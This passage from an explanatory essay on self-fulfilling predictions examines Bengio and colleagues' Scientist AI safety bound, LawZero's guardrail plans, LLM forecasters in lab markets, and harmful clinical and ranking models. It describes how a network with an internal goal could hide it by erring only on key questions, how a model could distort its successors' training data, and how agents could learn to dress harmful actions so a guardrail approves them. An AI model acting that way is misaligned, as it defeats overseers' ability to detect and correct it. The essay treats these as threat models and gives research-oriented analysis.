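For example, suppose that in each band at most one random network in a million is dangerous, and that training makes this share at most 100 times larger. Then at most one trained Predictor in 10,000 is dangerous in each band, and therefore overall. This is essentially the whole proof, which Bengio and colleagues describe as just algebra once we assume that C_bad exists. Some finite C_bad will usually exist, so what matters is whether the product of C_bad and the share of random networks that are dangerous is small.

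Their case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. They imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. The Predictor would have to misjudge about 100 dangerous replies for each user, or 10,000 in all. If each error had a 1 percent chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

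They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But a neural network's errors often have common causes. A network that underestimates risk in long conversations could make all 10,000 errors because of that one flaw. If one network in 1,000 had the flaw, R_shell would be at least about one in 1,000, which is very different from the figure in the illustration.

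The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if they shared some feature that it rewards. Any such effect is hard to measure because the trained network must be compared with random networks that have the same loss, and almost no random network predicts that well. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can calculate either factor directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a band could refute a claimed value, but failing to find them would not prove it.

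The argument also requires that the posterior itself, with the guardrail in place, be safe over a whole series of answers. Suppose 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, far too little for the guardrail to block. If the increases add up, a one-in-a-million risk becomes about 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues say developers must check or assume that this doesn't happen. This resembles Leeper and Zha's small monthly pushes, which looked normal one at a time but together amounted to a new policy.

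Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can rely on a simpler result. With enough computing power, and if the assumptions about accuracy hold, the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior is. The result does not cover Predictors that are not yet close to the posterior.

Besides honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, Bengio and colleagues exclude several dangers from the argument:

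- queries designed to trick the system
- data or a prior that someone has rigged
- agents built on top of the Predictor
- several such Predictors interacting.

The last exclusion matters for public forecasts, because readers may consult several oracles and each oracle would have to predict the effects of the others.

### The assumption that the future works like the past

Under Requirement 3.32 of the paper, every future event must share its causal mechanism with some past event. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the laws of physics, which are the same at all times and places. For an oracle that forecasts the economy, the requirement amounts to policy invariance, the property economists after Lucas wanted from their models.

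The claim is about mechanisms, so it can hold even if correlations change. In the earlier example, a central bank begins to rescue any bank whose published risk is above 50 percent, and depositors stop withdrawing their money when they see a high figure. The rule that depositors withdraw when the figure is high no longer holds, but the deeper rule that they withdraw when they expect to lose money otherwise may still hold. The requirement can therefore still be met when people's behaviour changes, if the Predictor's model captures the deeper rule.

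Past data may not reveal the deeper rule. Suppose two theories fit the records equally well. Under one, depositors trust the rescue promise, and a published forecast of 60 percent leads to a 10 percent chance of a run. Under the other, they doubt the promise, and the chance is 70 percent. If the posterior gives the theories equal weight, the predicted chance is 40 percent. That reflects the evidence, but it is 30 points off whichever theory is true, and the error would affect every bank at once.

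The guardrail would at least still detect a considerable risk in this case. It would give less protection if decades of data had led the posterior to assign nearly all its probability to a theory that became inadequate when people began to rely on the oracle. The safety bound would not detect this problem because it defines dangerous Predictors by the posterior's estimates, so a Predictor that matched a badly mistaken posterior could count as safe.

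Fornasiere and colleagues list the Lucas critique among several names for the problem that predictions change what they predict. But treating an announcement as an intervention addresses only part of Lucas's argument. The self-consistency check changes one published answer and leaves the rule for all other answers unchanged. Lucas was concerned with what happens when people learn that the rule itself has changed, as they would if banks, newspapers and ministries all began using the same oracle.

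Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. This would help the Predictor learn that its answers have effects. This data would probably reveal little about an oracle that everyone reads, just as a trial of a routing app with a few drivers may not show what happens when the whole city uses it. Later versions would need data from real use to learn about that case.

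### Learning from a world that earlier answers changed

Once a training run is over, the rules allow developers to record what happened after people read the Predictor's answers and add this to the larger dataset for the next run. Bengio and colleagues argue that training still never rewards a Predictor for shaping future data, because the current run uses fixed data. This is their reply to the possible objection that the oracle could influence its successors through these records.

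This reply deals with the incentive, but the next version still learns from data that the last version's forecasts influenced. If the records include the published forecasts, the new version can in principle separate their effects from other causes. But as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed, this generally isn't possible if similar cases always received the same forecast. Developers might have to let the scaffold vary its answers slightly, which is risky when the question is whether a bank will fail.

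The wider safety argument also requires neutral data, though the theorem itself does not. For the first version, this mainly means that nobody has rigged the dataset, but by the tenth, it also means that none of the earlier nine distorted the records. If a dangerous Predictor arose by accident, it could influence later data even without a reward for doing so. The next version would then be trained to match a posterior based on distorted records, and matching that posterior might not be safe.

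### A goal that forms inside the network

Training could also produce a goal that nobody rewarded. Planning helps solve many hard problems, so a network might develop an internal process that plans and pursues aims because this helps it predict. Such a network could answer almost every question correctly and get wrong only the few that mattered to its aim.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the aim would be hard to hide. The Explainer must put its reasoning into plain statements, and the Predictor must give each one a probability. An aim left out of these statements would have to show up as coordinated errors, which they argue are rare at every level of loss. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder to carry out. They concede that a network could hold beliefs it cannot express in words.

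The loss alone might not reveal such a network. If safety questions make up 1 percent of the training and the network gets one in a thousand of them wrong, only one question in 100,000 is affected. The reply therefore depends on coordinated errors being rare, but a goal could cause thousands of them together. If networks with goals also learned faster than others, training would favour them and C_bad could be large, even though no training signal was based on consequences.

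This seems to me the hardest objection to answer without experiments.

Bengio and colleagues propose comparing networks that have the same loss and checking whether anything that guides training, such as the gradients, predicts which networks are dangerous. If something does, C_bad is probably large.

### Selection by buyers and developers

Even if every training run follows the rules, people still choose which Predictors to keep. According to the paper's introduction, results after deployment must not influence the selection of future Predictors. But the formal requirement covers only the loss, the updates and the choice between saved versions within a training run, so it doesn't restrict which Predictors customers keep.

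Customers might well choose less safe guardrails. A guardrail that slightly underestimates risk blocks fewer actions, so a company may find it more convenient than an accurate one. If several suppliers compete, the guardrails that sell best could be those that consistently underestimate risk across many decisions.

A single choice can do only limited harm. If each Predictor has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, then a buyer who tries ten and keeps one has at most a one in 1,000 chance of keeping a dangerous one. Repeated selection is more worrying, because developers may build each new generation by copying and varying the last winner, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. The bound also covers only the harmful events that people have specified, so a Predictor that slightly understated default risks, benefiting the lenders who bought it, might never count as dangerous.

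A strict ban on selecting Predictors by the effects of their forecasts would be hard to defend. If a Predictor's forecasts kept starting bank runs, its developers ought to withdraw it. They could respect the design by changing the scaffold's release criteria first and retraining only to correct errors in the forecasts. But they would still be using the forecasts' consequences to decide which Predictor not to use.

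### How far LawZero has got

As of late 2026, the Scientist AI is still mostly a design. The paper by Bengio and colleagues contains no experiments and sets out requirements for rewriting the training text without giving a complete method. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and test the main components at scale. Canada and Germany have together promised up to $300 million, according to a Chinese-language PR Newswire release, *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*.

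LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November. The first use will be as a guardrail that estimates whether other AI systems' actions could cause harm and blocks the riskiest. *AI Safety*, by Bengio and Qinghua Lu, proposes combining the Predictor with limits on what agents can access, independent checks, and monitoring that the agents cannot detect or alter.

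Detailed criticism from outside LawZero still seems scarce. Heitzig proposes his rule as a way for the scaffold to choose between self-consistent answers, and he regards his work as complementary to the programme. He points out that keeping this choice out of training requires that no learning signal pass from the selected answer back to the network that made the estimates. Otherwise the network could learn to influence the selection.

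The podcast host Robert Wiblin, writing about an interview with Bengio, compares the Predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. The comparison fits how the Predictor is trained, but weather doesn't respond to forecasts, while the AI agents that LawZero's guardrail will monitor may respond to its predictions. If developers train these agents to get more actions approved, the agents could learn to propose harmful actions in forms that the guardrail rates as safe. The guardrail would then face Lucas's problem in its first job, because its data would describe agents that had not yet adapted to it.

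## What has been measured when people act on predictions?

The newspaper and crop market examples use invented reaction functions. Economists have studied how people forecast when their forecasts affect the outcome by setting up small laboratory markets and paying participants for accuracy. Other researchers have studied predictions used in schools and on search engines, and have worked out what hospitals would see if they relied on a harmful model.

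### Markets made of forecasts

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, describe an experiment with 78 people in Amsterdam, mostly students. They worked in groups of six and forecast a price for 50 rounds. In six of the thirteen groups, high forecasts lowered the price, as in Muth's crop market:

price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) + noise.

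In the other seven groups, high forecasts raised the price, as happens when investors buy shares that they expect to go up:

price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3) + noise.

Both markets have a single fixed point, at 60, and forecasts move the price equally strongly in both. The participants didn't know the equations and couldn't see one another's forecasts. Each could earn up to half a euro per round, depending on accuracy.

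In markets where high forecasts lowered the price, it usually settled close to 60 in fewer than ten rounds. In markets where high forecasts raised the price, it drifted slowly above and below 60, and in two groups it seemed to hover above 60. Yet people earned nearly the maximum in both kinds of market. Their forecasts became accurate sooner in the drifting markets, where most members of every group had forecast within 5 percent of the price by round 4, compared with round 8 in the other markets.

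The equations show how people could accurately forecast a price that was wrong. Suppose everyone forecasts 70. In the drifting market, the price is then about 69.5, so each person misses by half a point and earns more than 99 percent of the maximum. In the other market, the price is about 50.5 and nobody earns anything. Rewarding accuracy therefore corrects a shared mistake quickly when forecasts move the price away from the predicted value, but hardly at all when they move it toward that value.

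If everyone in a drifting market had repeated the last price, the gap to 60 would have halved about every 14 rounds. People did worse because they extrapolated trends. The published version, *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009), concludes that the crop-like markets confirm rational expectations, while the other kind are likely to show large swings and lasting departures from the fundamental price.

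The experiment also bears on Muth's argument that individual errors hardly matter if they aren't strongly correlated. Although people forecast separately, on average more than 60 percent of the squared error came from the whole group being off in the same direction. Part of that shared error came from unpredictable noise in the price, but in the drifting markets people also agreed closely on prices far from 60.

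### Language models as the forecasters

*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) repeated both markets in spring 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of people. In the crop-like market, GPT-4 took 10 to 15 rounds to settle at 60 and GPT-3.5 took about 25. In the other market, GPT-4 quickly settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced a long rise and fall much like a bubble. The models' strategies were more alike than people's, which matters if many traders consult the same model. When GPT-4 had access to its reasoning from only one earlier round, instead of three or more, it failed to settle in either market.

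Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 newer models in a more difficult market, which Hommes and others had used with people in 2008. Six forecasters predict the next round's price of a share that pays an average dividend of 3, when the interest rate is 5 percent. The current price is then

price = (average forecast for the next round + 3) / 1.05.

The fundamental price is again 60, which forecasters could calculate because they know the dividend and the interest rate. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds.

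| Forecasters in the market | Share of markets with a bubble |
|---|---|
| People | 83% |
| Only o3, only o3-mini, only OLMO-Think or only Qwen3-14B | 100% |
| Only Qwen3-32B | 40% |
| Only one of the ten other models | 0% |
| Six different models together | 52% |

Of the ten models that never formed bubbles, three (GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini Flash) forecast 60 or very close to it. The other seven did not forecast well, and most of their forecasts were biased. More reasoning did not always help. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles with reasoning switched on but not with it switched off.

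The most worrying result came from the market that mixed six models. Only two of the six formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, and the other four included the reliable GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash. About half of the 50 mixed-market runs still produced a bubble, sometimes after a long calm. Testing each model separately would not have revealed this.

Saxena and colleagues then put one reliable model, either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini-3-Flash, in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend because forecasting 60 was earning them less than they could get. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 535 points per round, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. However, Gemini-3-Flash made the price swings sharper, while GPT-5 Mini dampened them. A forecaster can therefore destabilise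 a market just by trying to predict it accurately.

Forecasters in this market could also steer the price they are scored against. A forecaster's new number helps set the current price, which determines the score of its previous forecast. A forecaster whose last forecast was too high could raise its next one by 6 and lift the price by about 1. The reasoning that Saxena and colleagues quote from Gemini-3-Flash is about predicting the other forecasters, not about moving the price to improve an old forecast's score. An experiment on steering would have to compare this market with one where the new number could not affect the old score.

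Saxena and colleagues note that financial firms already use language models to give advice and to trade. Their simulation can't show how far this moves real prices, because the simulated price follows the forecasts automatically, while real investors can ignore a forecast. Also, none of the 15 models is among the strongest of late 2026.

### When a harmful model looks more accurate

Doctors sometimes use a predicted outcome to decide whom to treat. A model used this way can harm patients and still appear accurate afterwards, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

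In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because the side effects are severe. It reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now turning away the patients who would benefit and treating those who gain nothing from it.

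Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. In the fast group, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model correctly learns to predict 60 percent survival for the slow group and 40 percent for the fast group. The hospital then treats only patients with a forecast above 50 percent.

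| | Survivors, slow group | Survivors, fast group | AUC | Average squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Forecast decides | 60 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Forecast decides, model retrained | 60 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates patients, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Twenty more patients die under the new policy, yet both accuracy measures improve. The squared penalty falls because deaths in the fast group have become easier to predict, even though the forecast for that group is now 20 points too high.

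A calibration check would detect those 20 points. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in the setting they studied, a model can be calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it only if its use changes no patient's chances. A forecast of 40 percent followed by 20 percent survival is therefore evidence that using the model changed some patients' chances. But that evidence disappears once the hospital retrains the model on its new records. The model then predicts 20 percent for the fast group, the hospital withholds treatment, and 20 percent survive. The forecast has become a fixed point, and the new records contain no evidence that treatment would save anyone.

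A drop in accuracy does not mean that a model is doing harm, either. Suppose the hospital had started by treating nobody, then used the forecasts to treat the patients with the worst prospects. The number of survivors in the fast group would rise from 20 to 40, and the AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the two policies by the change in AUC would abandon this one and keep the one that reduces survival.

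In Hudson's intensive care example, the predictor scored best with a forecast that kept patients from getting extra care. In the radiotherapy example, no model has a motive, and the harm comes from an honest forecast and a bad rule for using it. The hospital asked how long patients would live, when it needed to know how much longer they would live with treatment. Two conditional predictions for the fast group, 40 percent with radiotherapy and 20 percent without, would have exposed the mistake.

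The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or nobody. Van Amsterdam and colleagues tested it with simulations instead of patient records. The simulations produced harmful models that gained accuracy even when treatment effects were moderate, and some gained more than 0.1 in AUC, about as much as in the table. The policy is also realistic, since doctors have used prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer specifically to avoid over-treating patients with poor prospects.

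*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes a similar danger with forecasts of death, which can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. It contrasts these with forecasts of which patients will soon return to hospital, which are self-defeating when they prompt effective follow-up care.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' guidance at the time focused on monitoring predictive performance, which would not catch the harm in the table. They recommend randomized trials that give the model to some doctors but not others and compare how their patients fare.

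### Accurate warnings with little effect

In a natural experiment from 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools a risk score for every public middle school student, based on more than 40 characteristics, including test results and family income. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied the system with data on more than 200,000 students.

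The predictions were good. Nearly 97 percent of the students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70 percent of those labelled high-risk and about 90 percent of students statewide.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the warnings helped by comparing students just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 12 percent, so the warnings may have helped or had no effect. The estimate applies only to students near the cut-off, and the effect on students at much higher risk could be different.

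Earlier randomised trials of similar systems were no more encouraging. One covered 73 schools with roughly 38,000 students and assigned about half of the schools to adopt a warning system. After a year, slightly fewer students in those schools were chronically absent, but suspensions and low grades had not changed. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

One possible reason is that teachers can't tell from a score what to do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that Wisconsin gave schools no guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did. So we can't tell whether schools did little for the students they were warned about or did a lot that didn't work. About two-thirds of districts logged on regularly, and the estimate remained uncertain when Perdomo and colleagues looked only at schools that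 actively used the system.

Another explanation they offer is that finding the students at risk was never the main difficulty. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. Information about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income, identified students who needed help about as well as the individual scores did. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site that had investigated the system, that warnings based on whole schools or districts would be equally reliable and "much more actionable".

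The forecasts may have remained accurate partly because the warnings did little to change who graduated. If the warnings had prevented most of the dropouts they predicted, far more than 70 percent of the high-risk group would have graduated, and the system would have looked much worse at distinguishing future graduates from future dropouts.

In Wisconsin, changing the prediction barely changed the outcome, at least near the cut-off, unlike in the more alarming examples, where a published number moves a bank or a price. An oracle in that position has little power to steer outcomes, and its owners have little reason to consult it unless they can also act effectively on the answer.

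### How far a ranking moves clicks

Wisconsin's teachers had to log on to see a prediction and then decide how to respond. A search engine acts on its own predictions by ranking pages higher when it predicts people will want them. A higher position attracts more clicks, so the predictions partly make themselves true.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how strong this effect is. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results before they appeared. The extension chose the arrangement at random for each search, so differences in clicks between arrangements must come from the arrangement, not the quality of the pages. Over five months, it recorded about 57,000 of the participants' everyday searches.

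| Change to Google's results page | Fall in clicks on the page Google had ranked first |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 42% |
| Moved down two places | more than 50% |
| Moved down, with advertisements or shopping boxes added | 66% |

A page that would get 100 clicks in first place thus gets about 58 in second, although its content and the searcher's question are the same. The last row covers only searches where Google would normally show such boxes. The effect was larger when a search had many possible results. It also seemed larger on Microsoft's Bing, but participants used Bing too rarely for a precise estimate.

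An earlier estimate for advertisements was smaller. *Performative Power* (2022) used a 2015 study of search advertising to calculate that an advertisement in the first slot gets 21 percent more clicks than one in the second. This can't be compared directly with the 42 percent figure for ordinary results, which is a loss from moving down. That loss is equivalent to a gain of about 72 percent from moving up, more than three times the gain for advertisements.

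The share of people who click the first result greatly overstates the quality of a search ranking. Some people click that result because it answers their question, and others click it because it is at the top. Click records can't separate these two causes unless the results are randomly reordered. Similarly, a newspaper's record of accurate predictions about banks can't show whether what happened to a bank was due to its condition or to the headline.

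Almost nothing is at stake when someone clicks a link, so these numbers are weak evidence of how readily people would withdraw their savings or change their vote because of a prediction. The participants were also a small group who had agreed to install the extension. But the experiment measured real behaviour, and moving a result by one place had a large effect.

Google has itself chosen answers for their effects. In 2017 the European Commission fined its parent company 2.42 billion euros because Google had favoured its own price-comparison service. It had moved rival services down its search results, often by several places, and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed their rearrangements as a cautious version of Google's change, to put a lower limit on how much traffic it could have diverted.

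The Commission's case was about a decision by the company that ran the search engine, not about whether a ranking model trained only to predict clicks would learn to exploit its own influence. The extension could not be used to test that either, because it assigned the arrangements at random. To test for steering, researchers would need to let a model control the order, vary whether its score counts the clicks its own ranking causes, and see whether the ranking changes.
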